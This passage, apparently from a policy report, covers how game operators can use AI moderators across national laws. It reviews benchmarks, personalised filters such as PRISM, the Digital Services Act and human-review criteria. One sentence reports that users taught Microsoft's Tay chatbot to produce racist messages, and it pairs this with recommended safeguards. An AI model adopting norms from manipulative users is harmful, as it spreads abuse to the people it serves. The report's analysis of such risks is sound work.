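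On questions that named one jurisdiction, GPT-5.6 was right 99.6% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro was always right. Both also scored above 98% when they had to choose the right set of conclusions for all three places. But when they had to match each place with its own conclusion from a pool, GPT-5.6 got all three right only 43.7% of the time and Gemini 40.5%, compared with 86.9% for Claude Opus 4.8.

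Confusion between countries may not fully explain the low scores. When GPT-5.6 failed, it seems to have usually got all three places wrong, whereas a model that swapped two would still get the third right. A problem with the answer format could produce that pattern. The high scores may be inflated, because the researchers kept only questions on which three other models had agreed. Even so, the results support asking a model about one jurisdiction at a time.

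The models were also poor at citing the law behind their answers. GPT-5.6 nearly always answered the single-jurisdiction questions correctly, but it scored only 60 out of 100 for its citations on them. A notice to a player should therefore take the name of the law from the overlay, not from the model. The questions were multiple-choice with tidy facts, so the results don't show whether a model can tell if half a sentence shouted during a match is an insult under German law.

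Local language is a separate problem from local law. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) adapted Llama Guard 3 to Taiwan by training it on about 16,000 chatbot requests and forum post titles. On 665 test samples, its F1 score rose from 0.676 to 0.965. The original model missed 44% of the harmful samples. Most of the samples it missed were phrased as innocent-looking questions, a style common on Taiwanese forums, and some used Taiwanese Hokkien words written in Chinese characters.

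Another filter, Qwen3Guard, caught more harmful samples but also blocked ordinary political talk. At its strict setting, 18 of its 21 false alarms involved politics, including a request for a neutral statement by Taiwan's president on the war in Ukraine. An operator that uses one Chinese-language filter everywhere could also block harmless political talk.

A version of TWGuard trained on only 1,078 examples still scored 0.956, though with more false alarms, so a local filter may not need a huge dataset. The test samples came from the same pool as the training data, so performance on new material will probably be lower. None of the test samples came from chat between players.

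*Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 20 models' answers to 2,303 questions in Chinese complied with Chinese rules. Claude 4.5 complied in 98.3% of cases and Qwen3 in 98.0%, but Llama 3.1 70B in only 76.0%. On average, Chinese models did better than the others, especially on constitutional questions and "socialist core values". The study covers what models write themselves, so a model can comply by refusing to answer, but a moderator that refuses to assess a player's message has failed to reach a decision.

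The study's most useful result for moderation is how often the models judging the answers missed violations. On 249 answers that legal experts had also reviewed, a single judge, GPT-5.4-nano, was 94.4% accurate but caught only 59% of the violations, so an operator that looked only at accuracy would have thought it was doing well. Three models voting together, after learning from 50 expert corrections, caught 95.5%. The percentages imply that only 22 answers were violations, so a larger sample could change both detection rates considerably.

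### Accuracy and delay on game chat

Game chat is harder to classify than most of these texts. *In-game Toxic Detection* (Jia, 2026) attributes this to very short messages, slang and abbreviations. *ShriNep@EEUCA 2026* (2026) adds that methods developed for social media transfer poorly to games.

*Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* reports the accuracy, delay and cost of several models on messages from the game Dota 2. All the models are old, as the release years in the table show.

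| Model | Accuracy | Delay per message | Cost per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (2019), trained on game chat | 94.3% | 0.1 seconds | $5 |
| GPT-4 (2023), no examples | 91.0% | 1.1 seconds | About $1,400 |
| GPT-4, with similar past messages | 88.0% | 1.3 seconds | About $1,650 |
| Sentence-BERT (2019) with a simple classifier | 80.8% | 0.035 seconds | $0.50 |
| GPT-3.5 (2023), no examples | 79.0% | 0.7 seconds | $1,400 |

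DistilBERT's three-point lead over GPT-4 is not reliable, because the GPT models judged only 100 messages and the others judged 654. DistilBERT's accuracy also fell to 80% on a second sample. As on Bluesky, showing a model the most similar past messages made it less accurate. An operator can expect better accuracy from current large models, but it has to measure their delay on its own servers at its busiest hour.

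A newer system, *ToxiTwitch* (2026), combines a language model's representation of text and emotes with small classifiers. It reached nearly 80% accuracy in 0.06 seconds per message, fast enough for a live filter. It was built for chat on the streaming site Twitch, where viewers comment on a game they aren't playing.

The Ubisoft model that Yang and colleagues tested is based on BERT, which dates from 2018. It scored only 19% on Japanese chat, although most of those lines were attempts to trick the filter or translations from other languages. The researchers also note that their language-identification tool is less accurate on short text. A filter that picks its rules by language can therefore pick the wrong ones before it judges the message.

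They also tried labelling each English message with the game it came from, so that one model could adapt to two games. The label raised the average score from 42.5% to 43.2%, which is within the variation between training runs. A country label would probably do just as little to help a small model apply that country's law. For a live overlay, the operator will need a small classifier trained on examples from that country, and can use the large model for complaints.

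### How errors combine

Suppose the operator places a player in the right country 95% of the time, and the model applies that country's rule correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets both right in 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of cases. They may not be independent, since a player who hides behind a VPN may also disguise his words, but the figure would still be between 85% and 90%. If the message was spoken and the transcript is right 95% of the time, again independently, all three steps succeed in only 81.2% of cases.

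Putting a player in the wrong country doesn't change the result if the baseline bans the message anyway, or if neither country has an overlay. But a message in a lobby goes to many people. If the operator locates each player correctly 95% of the time, the chance that it has located everyone in a lobby of twelve correctly is 0.95^12, or about 54%.

When few messages break a rule, a model with 90% accuracy can also hide far more lawful messages than forbidden ones. Suppose an overlay should hide 100 of 10,000 messages, and the model is right about 90% of the forbidden ones and 90% of the lawful ones. It hides 90 forbidden messages and 990 lawful ones, so 11 out of 12 hidden messages should have been delivered. The operator can raise the threshold for hiding a message, but the model will then miss more of the forbidden ones.

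### A test plan

The operator should begin by sending the same message through the system several times, changing one fact each time. Lawyers and players from the countries concerned should agree on the correct results beforehand.

| Message | What changes | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| The message about the husband, with context showing that a man wrote it | The receiver's country | Hidden in Russia, delivered elsewhere |
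| The same message, with no context | The author's sex | Delivered everywhere, with "unsure" recorded for Russia |
| The same message, with context, in English, German and Russian | The language | The same result for each receiver |
| A Nazi slogan used as a taunt, in German and then in English | The wording | The baseline bans both, but only the German version can break section 86a |
| Any lawful message | The location becomes "unknown" | The system applies only the baseline |

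The third row matters because Wang and Suresh found that models take the language of a question as a clue to the country.

Next, the operator should keep separate counts of missed violations, false alarms and refusals for each combination of language and country, such as Russian speakers in Germany. An average can hide a serious failure like the weakness in Arabic that kept Roblox's chat switched off. If a filter raises no false alarms on 300 lawful messages, the operator can be about 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below 1%. Testing ten languages in ten countries to that standard would take 30,000 lawful messages, and nearly as many again to test for missed violations, so the operator should start with the combinations that have the most players or the most serious consequences.

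Changes in the law need their own test. Lu and colleagues' design, in which the same posts are labelled under an old policy and a new one, is a good model. *GMP* (2026), another recent benchmark, also focuses on changing rules. The operator should check that the new overlay changes the decisions it is meant to change and no others, and that appeals about older messages are still judged under the old version.

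A model may also rely on what it learned about a law in training and ignore the text it was given. To test for this, the operator can write an overlay for an invented country that bans any mention of teapots. If the model allows a post that says "nice teapot" there, it isn't following the overlay.

The last test checks for leaks, in which an overlay affects players it doesn't cover. The operator can run the same conversation in two copies of the lobby, one with a player in Russia and the other with a player in Canada instead. The other eleven players should receive the same messages in both. The author of a hidden message should also have the same record in both, with no extra warnings and no increased risk of a ban. The operator also has to check for later effects, because a message hidden under Russian law could end up in the training data for the baseline filter. Months later, players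 in Germany might then find their messages about their husbands blocked.

Before an overlay goes live, the operator can run it silently for a week or two, recording what the overlay would have hidden while still delivering everything the law allows. The operator should repeat all the tests whenever it changes the model. Majumdar and colleagues found that when Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 disagreed about a post, they often relied on different parts of the same policy. A new model can therefore change how an operator treats its players even if nobody edits the rulebook.

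## Let players and communities choose their norms

Many arguments among players have little to do with law. Some friends enjoy trading insults that strangers would find unbearable. An operator has to write the baseline itself, but it can let players settle some questions of taste by choosing a norm set, a package of conduct rules or sensitivity settings.

### Filters, room rules and outside services

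The choice can belong to each player, to whoever runs a server or room, or to an outside moderation service that players subscribe to.

Xbox lets each player choose among four text filters, from "Friendly" to "Unfiltered", and starts child accounts on the strictest. The setting changes only what that player receives and doesn't punish the sender.

In Minecraft's Java edition, anyone can run a server, decide who may enter and install software that enforces their own rules. One server may forbid swearing, while another lets players rob each other's houses. But since 2022, Microsoft, which owns the game, has been able to ban a player from every online server, including those it doesn't run, over reported chat. Many players and server owners objected, and some installed software that stops the reports from working. The dispute was over whether a community's rules can replace Microsoft's baseline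 rules or only add to them.

Mastodon is a social network that connects independently run servers, each with its own rules. A server can't change what another one allows, so its main defence is to block that server entirely, and many servers share lists of which ones to block. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media*, compared five popular lists and interviewed 12 moderators. The lists differed widely in their aims, criteria and transparency about decisions. A user who has done nothing wrong can lose contact with much of the network because popular servers block the one he joined. Game servers that pool their ban lists could shut out innocent players in a similar way, so each entry should at least include a reason and a date.

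Bluesky opened its moderation to outside services in March 2024. These services, called labelers, attach labels such as "rude" to posts or accounts, and each subscriber decides whether the app should hide posts with a given label, show a warning or ignore the label. Bluesky (2024) gives the example of a "Spider Shield" that hides photos of spiders. Subscribers can also send reports to a labeler of their choice. Bluesky's own moderation still applies, and anyone who wants to avoid it has to use a different app.

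By May 2024, 62 labelers had registered and 36 had issued at least one label, according to *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024). Outside labelers issued 89% of all labels that April, but the busiest did fairly mechanical work, such as marking images that had no text description. One labeled spoilers for Japanese players of Final Fantasy XIV, and the labeler's author reported trouble with false positives even on that narrow task.

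An outside service would be harder to add to a live game than to Bluesky, where posts are public and stay up, so a late label is still useful. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, found that the company's own service typically labelled pornography within about seven seconds but took 8.4 days to label a post as rude, by which time a match would be long over. A game would also have to send private chat to servers run by someone else. It would be safer for outside groups to supply word lists or small classifiers that the operator runs on its own servers.

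Extra services also don't make up for a weak default, because users who don't find and subscribe to them get only the default. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, Singh and colleagues judged that Bluesky's default service had caught only 22% of the harmful ones.

### PRISM, a filter that learns from one player

A filter with four levels can't accommodate someone who enjoys swearing but hates threats. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system, PRISM, that learns a separate tolerance for each kind of harm.

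PRISM keeps a profile of each user that sets a threshold for each of ten dimensions, including insult, humiliation, dehumanisation and violence. A low threshold means the user objects even to mild cases. A new user starts with the population's median thresholds, and the system adjusts them as the user flags some messages and not others.

When a message arrives, a manager agent reads it and picks one to three experts to assess it. The experts are a "sociologist", a "linguist" and a "psychologist", each a language model with its own instructions. The manager tells them what the user is sensitive to, in both numbers and words. For example, it describes a threshold below 0.15 as "extremely sensitive". If the experts disagree, the manager can call on a "ghost" agent, which simulates the user and judges the message as the user might. A final agent weighs their opinions and decides whether to hide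 the message.

The user's reaction then changes the profile. Suppose his threshold on some dimension is t and the experts scored the message at severity s. If he flags the message and s is below t, the new threshold is (1 − α)t + αs. If he doesn't flag it and s is more than 0.1 above t, the same formula raises the threshold. The learning rate α is 0.1 + 0.2(1 − κ), where κ is the number of messages he has rated divided by 100, capped at 1.

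For example, a player who has rated 50 messages has a κ of 0.5 and an α of 0.2. If his threshold for insults is 0.6 and he flags an insult of severity 0.3, the threshold drops to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54. After 100 ratings, the same flag would lower it only to 0.57.

The flaw in this rule is that it updates every dimension, including those unrelated to the complaint. Suppose the same player flags a vicious insult that scores 0.9 for insult and 0 for violence, and both thresholds are at 0.6. The insult threshold doesn't move, because the message was already above it. The violence threshold falls to 0.48, although he hasn't objected to any violence. He could raise it again by accepting violent messages, but the filter may now hide them before he can. The operator of such a filter should update only the dimensions the player complained about and let him look through what it has hidden.

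### How well PRISM worked

Gajewska and colleagues tested PRISM on an existing collection of 39,565 social media comments, which 7,912 people had rated for hate speech. They chose 100 raters, from very strict to very lenient, who had each judged 10 to 25 comments. PRISM had to predict which comments each rater had called hateful.

A filter that treated everyone alike reached a macro F1 of 61.8%. A single model given the person's profile scored 74.5%, and PRISM with all its agents scored 81.5%. The abstract's "up to a 32% improvement in accuracy" is the relative gain from 61.8% to 81.5%, a difference of about 20 percentage points. Nearly two-thirds of that gain came from giving the model a profile, and the rest came from the extra agents.

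BERTweet, a much smaller model trained on tweets, scored 80.5% on the same collection without any information about individual readers. Gajewska and colleagues took that figure from another study, which presumably scored BERTweet against pooled ratings. Predicting the common view is easier than predicting one person's, so the one-point gap is a poor measure of what personalisation adds.

PRISM missed only two of the 752 comments that its users had called hateful, but it also hid 311 of the 950 they had accepted, or about a third. Gajewska and colleagues defend this by arguing that seeing unwanted abuse usually does more harm than losing a harmless message. That may be true of a feed, but a player can lose a match because he missed one message.

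The test may also overstate how well PRISM works. It used 1,702 judgments, or 17 per person, which is about as many as these people had made in total, so the profiles may have been built partly from the answers they were tested on. Another experiment by Gajewska and colleagues is better evidence that profiles help, because it held back judgments for testing. In that experiment, both personalised systems beat the universal filter after only two ratings. Neither experiment involved live users, though, and a person who calls a comment hateful doesn't necessarily want a filter to hide it.

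PRISM makes between three and six model calls to judge one message for one reader. In a lobby of twelve, each message has eleven readers, so judging it for all of them would take 33 to 66 calls. A game could keep the profiles and drop most of the agents. One small classifier could score each message once on every dimension, and ordinary software could compare the scores with each player's thresholds.

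### Should AI follow one set of norms?

PRISM is one answer to the wider question of how an AI system should serve people who disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of pluralism. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from whichever perspective it is told to adopt.

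A moderator can present several reasonable views when it explains a decision, but it still has to either deliver a message or hide it. Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating opinion surveys but would be absurd in a filter, which might hide a joke in 30% of matches because 30% of players dislike it. Norm sets require steerability because the same model has to apply different rules in different rooms. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also puts personalisation under steerability.

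Sorensen and colleagues note that somebody still has to decide which perspectives a model may adopt, and warn that broad labels can reduce people to stereotypes. A norm set called "Middle Eastern" would stereotype people, while one called "no swearing, friendly insults allowed" describes only conduct.

An operator also has to check that the model is following the norm set. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of models that make decisions for organisations, found that in one domain, models with similar accuracy could differ greatly in how closely they followed the organisation's way of deciding. Most chat is acceptable under any norm set, so a model could score well without following its instructions. The operator should test it mainly on messages that two norm sets treat differently.

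Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, go further and argue against looking for one universal set of norms. They reject the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on a single ethics. They argue that some disagreements last, and that societies hold together through courts, conventions and habits of compromise. AI should therefore learn what is appropriate in each setting. They propose giving it more information about its context, letting communities shape its norms, updating those norms continually and spreading authority among users, developers, platforms and regulators.

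In an earlier paper, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) suggest that each online community could tune a moderation bot to its own rules and history, while the company behind the model keeps responsibility for basic safety and legal limits. They cite research in which classifiers gave drag queens' posts high toxicity scores because the classifiers didn't recognise playful insults.

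One worry is that this amounts to relativism, with any community's norms as good as any other's. Leibo and colleagues reply that norms can vary while the methods for managing conflict can still be studied rigorously. This reply is incomplete because those methods need some fixed rules, such as a ban on driving out the losing side. Leibo and colleagues partly concede this when they defend certain procedural norms and the condemnation of extreme acts as practical protections for pluralism. An operator's baseline can protect pluralism in the same way.

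Context also raises privacy problems, because a model can judge a joke better with data on the speaker's age, race or sexuality. Leibo and colleagues suggest processing this data on the user's device. They also think it may be unnecessary if people sort themselves into communities, since each community's norms would supply the context. This works well for a server where people like to swear, but less well for a server for gay players, because joining it can reveal a player's sexuality.

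If a model learns norms from its users, some of them can teach it bad ones. In 2016, a group of users taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to produce racist messages. Leibo and colleagues recommend checking whether users are trustworthy and adopting new norms only after they pass tests. A game needs both safeguards, because a few dozen players can report the same harmless word on the same evening.

Much of Leibo and colleagues' case depends on people being able to leave a community. They draw on a model by the economist Charles Tiebout, in which people move to the community whose rules and services suit them, and communities improve as a result. They acknowledge that social ties may make moving too hard.

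Leibo and colleagues hold that when one person's customised AI deals with other people, the group's norms take priority over its owner's settings. This doesn't resolve what to do in matchmaking, where twelve strangers who have just met have no shared norms yet, so the operator has to supply some.

### Disagreement within a community

Letting each community decide also assumes that its members broadly agree. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group have taken over for their own use. They studied the n-word, the f-word (an anti-gay slur) and the b-word (an insult against women).

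The researchers recruited 21 people through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers. Each person annotated uses of one slur their own community had reclaimed, in 100 texts drawn from Twitter and existing hate-speech datasets. They marked, among other things, whether the use was derogatory and whom it targeted. They also said whether a moderation model should report the text as hate speech, first assuming the author belonged to the group and then assuming the author didn't. Seven participants also gave interviews.

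Chance and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when agreement is no better than random. Researchers usually consider 0.80 high. No question scored above 0.33 for any of the three words.

| Question | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Report it if the author belongs to the group? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
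| Report it if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

The interviews suggest some reasons. One trans participant hadn't reclaimed the f-word because they saw it as belonging to gay men. Others said their view of a word had changed as they joined new communities or learned more about its history.

The sample is small and, as the researchers say, doesn't represent any of the three communities. The task may also have lowered agreement, because annotators received no training and saw each text without the surrounding conversation, and some texts used a word in an unrelated sense, such as British slang for cigarettes. The low scores therefore don't measure how divided Black or gay players are, but they do show that an operator can't treat a few members' answer about what a slur means as the community's rule.

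Chance and colleagues also compared the annotators with Perspective API, a widely used tool for scoring toxic text. For the n-word, the average gap between the tool's score and the share of annotators who would report a text was 0.42 if the author was Black and 0.14 if the author was an outsider. A game that relied on such a tool would probably punish Black players for talking among themselves.

Chance and colleagues oppose guessing authors' identities to correct this, because doing so would support surveillance. A rule for a particular room can avoid the need to guess. A server run by gay players could allow a reclaimed word in its rooms, and a member who hates the word could hide it for himself. The rule would still have to forbid using the word as an attack, and the members would have to settle the hard cases themselves.

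### Three players in one room

Suppose three strangers meet in a cooperative game with text chat. Ines filters out only insults, Yuki filters out only swearing, and Marek filters out nothing. Marek sends two messages, "This boss is f---ing impossible" and "Wait at the door, you clown." The table compares four ways to handle these messages.

| Approach | The swearing | The insult |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest setting for everyone | Hidden from both | Hidden from both |
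| Norm announced before entry (here, swearing allowed but no insults) | Both see it | Hidden from both |
| Matching by preference | The three don't meet | The three don't meet |
| Separate view for each player | Only Ines sees it | Only Yuki sees it |

Applying the strictest setting on each point gives the three of them a stricter room than any of them asked for. Larger rooms are also more likely to include someone with a strict setting. If 10% of players hide swearing and the game fills lobbies at random, about 72% of twelve-player lobbies (1 − 0.9^12) will contain at least one player who hides it. A player could also abuse the rule by choosing the strictest settings just to stop opponents from talking.

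When a room announces its norm, everyone follows the same conversation and an adjudicator has one rule to apply. Yuki may not like the norm, but she can see it before she joins and look for another room. She has less of a choice if all her friends are already in that room.

Matching players by preference would spare Yuki the decision, but it would divide the queue. Four yes-or-no settings produce 16 combinations, so 1,600 waiting players would split into groups of 100 on average, before the game sorts them by skill and region. The group for players who hide nothing may also attract those who most want to abuse others. An operator with enough players could instead match on two or three popular sets of norms.

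Giving each player a separate view respects everyone's settings, but hiding speech disrupts any live conversation. Ines, for example, never sees the instruction to wait. Roblox already rewrites some profanity, and rewriting this message as "Wait at the door" would let her see it.

An announced norm seems the best starting point for public rooms. Players can then add stricter filters to what they see, accepting that they may miss something. A private party of friends can agree on looser rules, as long as they stay within the baseline.

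### What players can't choose for others

A player's filter can't protect him from messages that harm him when other people read them. Suppose someone in the example lobby posts the German player's home address, or falsely says he was convicted of abusing a child. His filter might hide the message from him while ten other players read it. He would be worse off than without a filter, because he wouldn't know he had anything to report. The operator has to remove such messages for everyone under its baseline, whatever their settings.

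Personal filters can also leave the work of moderation to the people who receive the most abuse. Gajewska and colleagues recognise this risk and want the platform to keep enforcing basic safety. They also suggest letting users subscribe to filter profiles maintained by trusted civil-society groups, so that victims don't have to read and flag dozens of slurs to train a filter.

Players can give up some legal protections but not others. German prosecutors usually pursue an insult only if the victim asks, so friends who enjoy trading insults are unlikely to face prosecution. But Germany's ban on Nazi symbols doesn't depend on whether anyone present takes offence. Even if all twelve players in the lobby chose "Unfiltered", any German law that covered the slogan would still apply to them.

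Bluesky also combines user choice with legal restrictions. It runs separate labelers for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil, which apply to anyone who connects from those countries. According to Singh and colleagues, users can't change the labelers' settings, and the labelers don't publish descriptions of their labels as other services do. The German labeler had issued 68 labels, the Turkish one 31 and the Brazilian one 16, while the Indian and Russian ones had issued none. These few restrictions leave most choices to users, but Bluesky should explain them better.

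Children need safe defaults, because a child may not know what an unfiltered room is like until she has entered one. She should be able to make her filter stricter, but not looser than a limit for her age. Age checks make mistakes, so the operator should use the cautious setting when it is unsure of a player's age. PRISM, a filter that learns from feedback, starts a new user at the population median, which in most games would reflect adult tastes. It also treats a message that nobody flags as acceptable, so a child who is too frightened or embarrassed to report abuse would gradually loosen the filter. For children, the operator should let feedback make the filter stricter but never looser.

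Communities can also use their rules to get rid of people. Leibo and colleagues observe that a society can easily tolerate one odd individual but finds a subgroup that a larger group considers unacceptable much harder to tolerate. They call this "the hard problem of toleration" and say that personalisation doesn't address it. They also have no general answer for extremist communities, such as one that customises a chatbot to deny the Holocaust.

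Suppose a server with 100 members votes 80 to 20 to ban "politics", and its AI moderator then deletes a man's message about his husband. The player in Russia could hide such messages from his own view without affecting anyone else, but the server's rule makes its gay members hide an ordinary part of their lives or leave. A majority shouldn't be able to impose that, however fair the vote.

The operator can check for this by sending the moderator two messages from a man that differ by one word, "My husband shoots better than you" and "My wife shoots better than you", and comparing the results. If the moderator deletes only the first, the operator should reject the rule or correct how the model applies it. A server that is only for discussing chess may ban all talk about partners. The operator should repeat the comparison on real decisions every few months, because volunteers and models can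 both enforce a neutral rule against only one group.

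## Decide the case, explain it and hear the appeal

The operator of the invented lobby now has to answer both complaints. Assume that it is an American company with customers in Russia, that its baseline bans hate speech, and that it uses the sample overlay for Russia. Players saw a recording notice before their microphones opened, and the operator has a clip of the slogan from a rolling buffer.

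| | The Nazi slogan | The message about the husband |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Remove the Californian from the game | Delete the message and punish its author |
| Applicable law | US law protects the slogan from government punishment; Germany's section 86a probably doesn't reach the Californian | German law permits the message; Russia's propaganda ban may forbid showing it in Russia |
| Evidence | The clip, the chat log and the Californian's record | The chat log and each recipient's country |
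| Baseline | Breaks the rule against hate speech | Breaks no rule |
| Local overlay | None needed | Russia's |
| Measure | Three-day suspension; the game stops matching the two players | Hidden from the complainant's chat history; no penalty |
| Reach | Every country | The player in Russia only |

The law may require the operator to hide the message in Russia, but the other measures here are the operator's choice.

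### Reasons for the two decisions

A reviewer listens to the clip to check that the Californian meant the slogan as a taunt and wasn't quoting or mocking someone. The German player asked for him to be removed, but one slogan without a threat, from a player with a clean record, doesn't justify a permanent ban. The three-day ban is a judgment call, and another operator could defend two weeks.

Even if section 86a applied to the Californian, the operator would suspend him for three days under its own rule and leave any criminal case to a prosecutor. An operator whose baseline allowed everything the First Amendment protects would not suspend him, and could only offer the German player a mute button. Without a clip, the lobby's operator could offer the German player little more than that.

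The text filter had marked the message about the husband "unsure". Suppose the reviewer finds that the author mentioned being a man earlier in the chat. The message then fits the overlay's definition, and the operator hides it in Russia, though this does little for the complainant, who has already read it.

The operator refuses to punish the author because no law requires punishment. Under the strictest-law policy, it would delete the message for all twelve players. If it followed American law or refused Russia's demands, it would leave the message up and risk a fine or a block.

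### What the model may decide alone

An AI moderator could have drafted both decisions. Whether it should also issue them depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could repair it.

| Criterion | The model may decide | A person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | The operator can fully undo the measure | Some of the loss is permanent |
| Severity | The player loses a few minutes of chat | The player loses purchases, income or a tournament place |
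| Legal uncertainty | The rulebook gives a clear answer | The answer depends on how a court would read a law |
| Conflict of duties | The operator can obey every applicable law | Obeying one law means breaking another |
| Risk from a state | Neither the decision nor its record could expose a player | A government could use either against a player or his family |

A case should go to a person if it meets any of the criteria in the right-hand column. The message about the husband meets two, legal uncertainty and risk from a state, so it should go to a person even though hiding one message is a very mild measure. The suspension is a closer call because the rule is clear, but the Californian's weekend suspension can't be undone once it has been served. A person should therefore confirm it, while the model can impose a ten-minute mute on its own.

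Bradshaw and Jackson note that automated systems can mistake beginners who keep losing for players who are sabotaging the match, so people should review such cases too. This needn't require a large staff. Ubisoft's model flags about 50 players per game per day, so a reviewer who spent ten minutes on each would need just over eight hours a day for each game.

A person should also approve any rule that will penalise many accounts at once. In 2004, a glitch let players of Star Wars Galaxies counterfeit the game's currency, which then passed from player to player. The moderators couldn't tell who had made it, so they banned everyone who held any. When friends of the banned players protested in the game's spaceports, the moderators teleported them into empty space. Bradshaw and Jackson overstate the damage when they say that failures like these killed the game, which ran until 2011.

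### Reporting a player to the authorities

Neither message in the lobby justifies a report to the police. Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to report information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The slogan threatens nobody's life. If the German player thinks the slogan was a crime, he can go to the police himself, and the operator can respond if the police send a valid request.

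Under Article 18, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, an operator must send these reports to the authorities of the EU country where the crime may occur, or where the suspect or the victim is. If the operator can't tell which country that is, it must inform the authorities where it is based or has its legal representative, or Europol, the EU's police agency. The article does not require an operator to report a player to Russia.

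A person needs to decide separately whether to report a player to the police, even if someone has already approved a ban, because the operator can lift a ban but can't take back information it has given the police. A ban depends on whether the player broke a rule. Before reporting him, staff have to ask whether someone is in danger, which police force can help, how little data it needs and what that state might do to the player.

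Real threats are also so rare that even a very accurate model would mostly report innocent people. Suppose ten million messages contain ten real threats to life, and a model catches all ten but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The police would receive about 10,000 false reports along with the ten real ones.

The model should therefore pass suspected threats to trained staff and have no tool for contacting the authorities itself. Article 18 requires operators to report promptly, so someone has to be on duty at night.

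### Which game operators the Digital Services Act covers

Much of the games industry assumed that the act didn't apply to it, according to *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026). The act's duties depend on what a service does and how large it is, not on whether its provider calls it a game.

| Type of service | Example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
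| Hosting service of any size | A game that stores players' messages, avatars or worlds | Explain its rules (Article 14), accept notices of illegal content (16), give reasons (17), report threats to life (18) |
| Online platform, unless run by a small firm | A game that also makes this content available to the public | Hear complaints (20) and take part in out-of-court settlement (21) |
| Very large online platform | Roblox | Assess risks to society, undergo yearly audits and give researchers data |

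A small firm has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. A platform counts as very large at 45 million monthly users in the EU. Roblox has 46.6 million and is the first dedicated gaming platform to be designated as very large, according to Slaughter and May (2026). The European Commission has given it until January 2027 to meet the extra duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, 31 August 2026). The Dutch regulator ACM had already opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act into how Roblox protects minors, so the ordinary duties don't depend on that designation.

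A match lobby is harder to classify. Krack and de Meyere (2024), in *Virtual worlds, real risks*, explain that a service is an online platform only if it makes stored content available to a potentially unlimited number of people. A space can count as public if it admits users automatically, but not if a person chooses whom to admit. By that test a matchmaking lobby looks public, even though it holds only twelve people, and a party of friends doesn't. Live speech that the game never stores may not be hosted content. Krack and de Meyere also point out that the act doesn't define "information", so it is unclear whether an avatar's behaviour counts.

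### What the act requires

Article 14 requires operators to use plain language in their terms to describe their restrictions, including any use of algorithms and human review. If mainly minors use the service, they must be able to understand the explanation. Operators must also enforce their rules proportionately and with regard to users' fundamental rights.

The act defines illegal content as content that breaks the law of the EU or a member state, so a breach of Russian law doesn't count. Under the act, when the operator hides a German player's message because of the Russian overlay, it is enforcing its own terms. The operator therefore has to state in those terms that it applies local restrictions, and the German player can argue that this restriction is disproportionate.

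Article 17 requires a statement of reasons when an operator restricts content, payments, the service or an account. The statement must give:

- the measure and, where relevant, its territorial scope and duration
- the facts behind it, and whether a notice of illegal content prompted the decision
- any use of automated tools to find the content or make the decision
- the law or contract term the operator relied on, and why it applies
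- the ways to contest the decision

If the operator has the user's electronic contact details, it must send the statement by the time the restriction starts. The statement may identify the person who sent the notice only where that is strictly necessary. The article has no exception for minor measures, so even masking a swear word may require a statement if game chat counts as hosted content. An operator can probably manage no more than one line on the screen with a link to the details.

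Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. People who reported illegal content can also complain about the result. The German player said the slogan was a crime, so his report may qualify, but a click on a button marked "hate speech" might not. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not leave those decisions to automated tools alone, but this doesn't clearly require a person to decide every complaint from the start. In January 2026, the European Parliament written question *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) asked the Commission how it enforces this ban on purely automated decisions.

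Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified body outside the company, free or for a nominal fee. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in highly complex cases. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. Users who lose don't have to pay the platform's costs unless they clearly acted in bad faith. Both sides must take part in good faith, but the decision isn't binding, and the user can still go to court. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* confirms that people can also use this route when a platform rejects their notice of illegal content.

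Of the three players, only the German one is in the EU and can clearly rely on these rights. The operator should still explain its decision to all three and let them appeal, because a single procedure is easier to run and the Californian has the most to lose from a wrong decision.

### Two sample notices

The Californian receives this notice about a decision under the operator's own rules:

> We have suspended your account for three days. On 5 December 2026, you used a Nazi slogan to taunt another player in voice chat. This breaks rule 4 of our code of conduct, which bans hate speech. The suspension applies in every country and ends on 8 December at 18:00 UTC. We acted after a report. Software located the recording, and a member of our staff listened to it and made the decision. We have not decided whether you broke any law. You can appeal free of charge until 5 June 2027. Someone who did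 not make this decision will review your appeal.

The German player receives this one about the local legal restriction:

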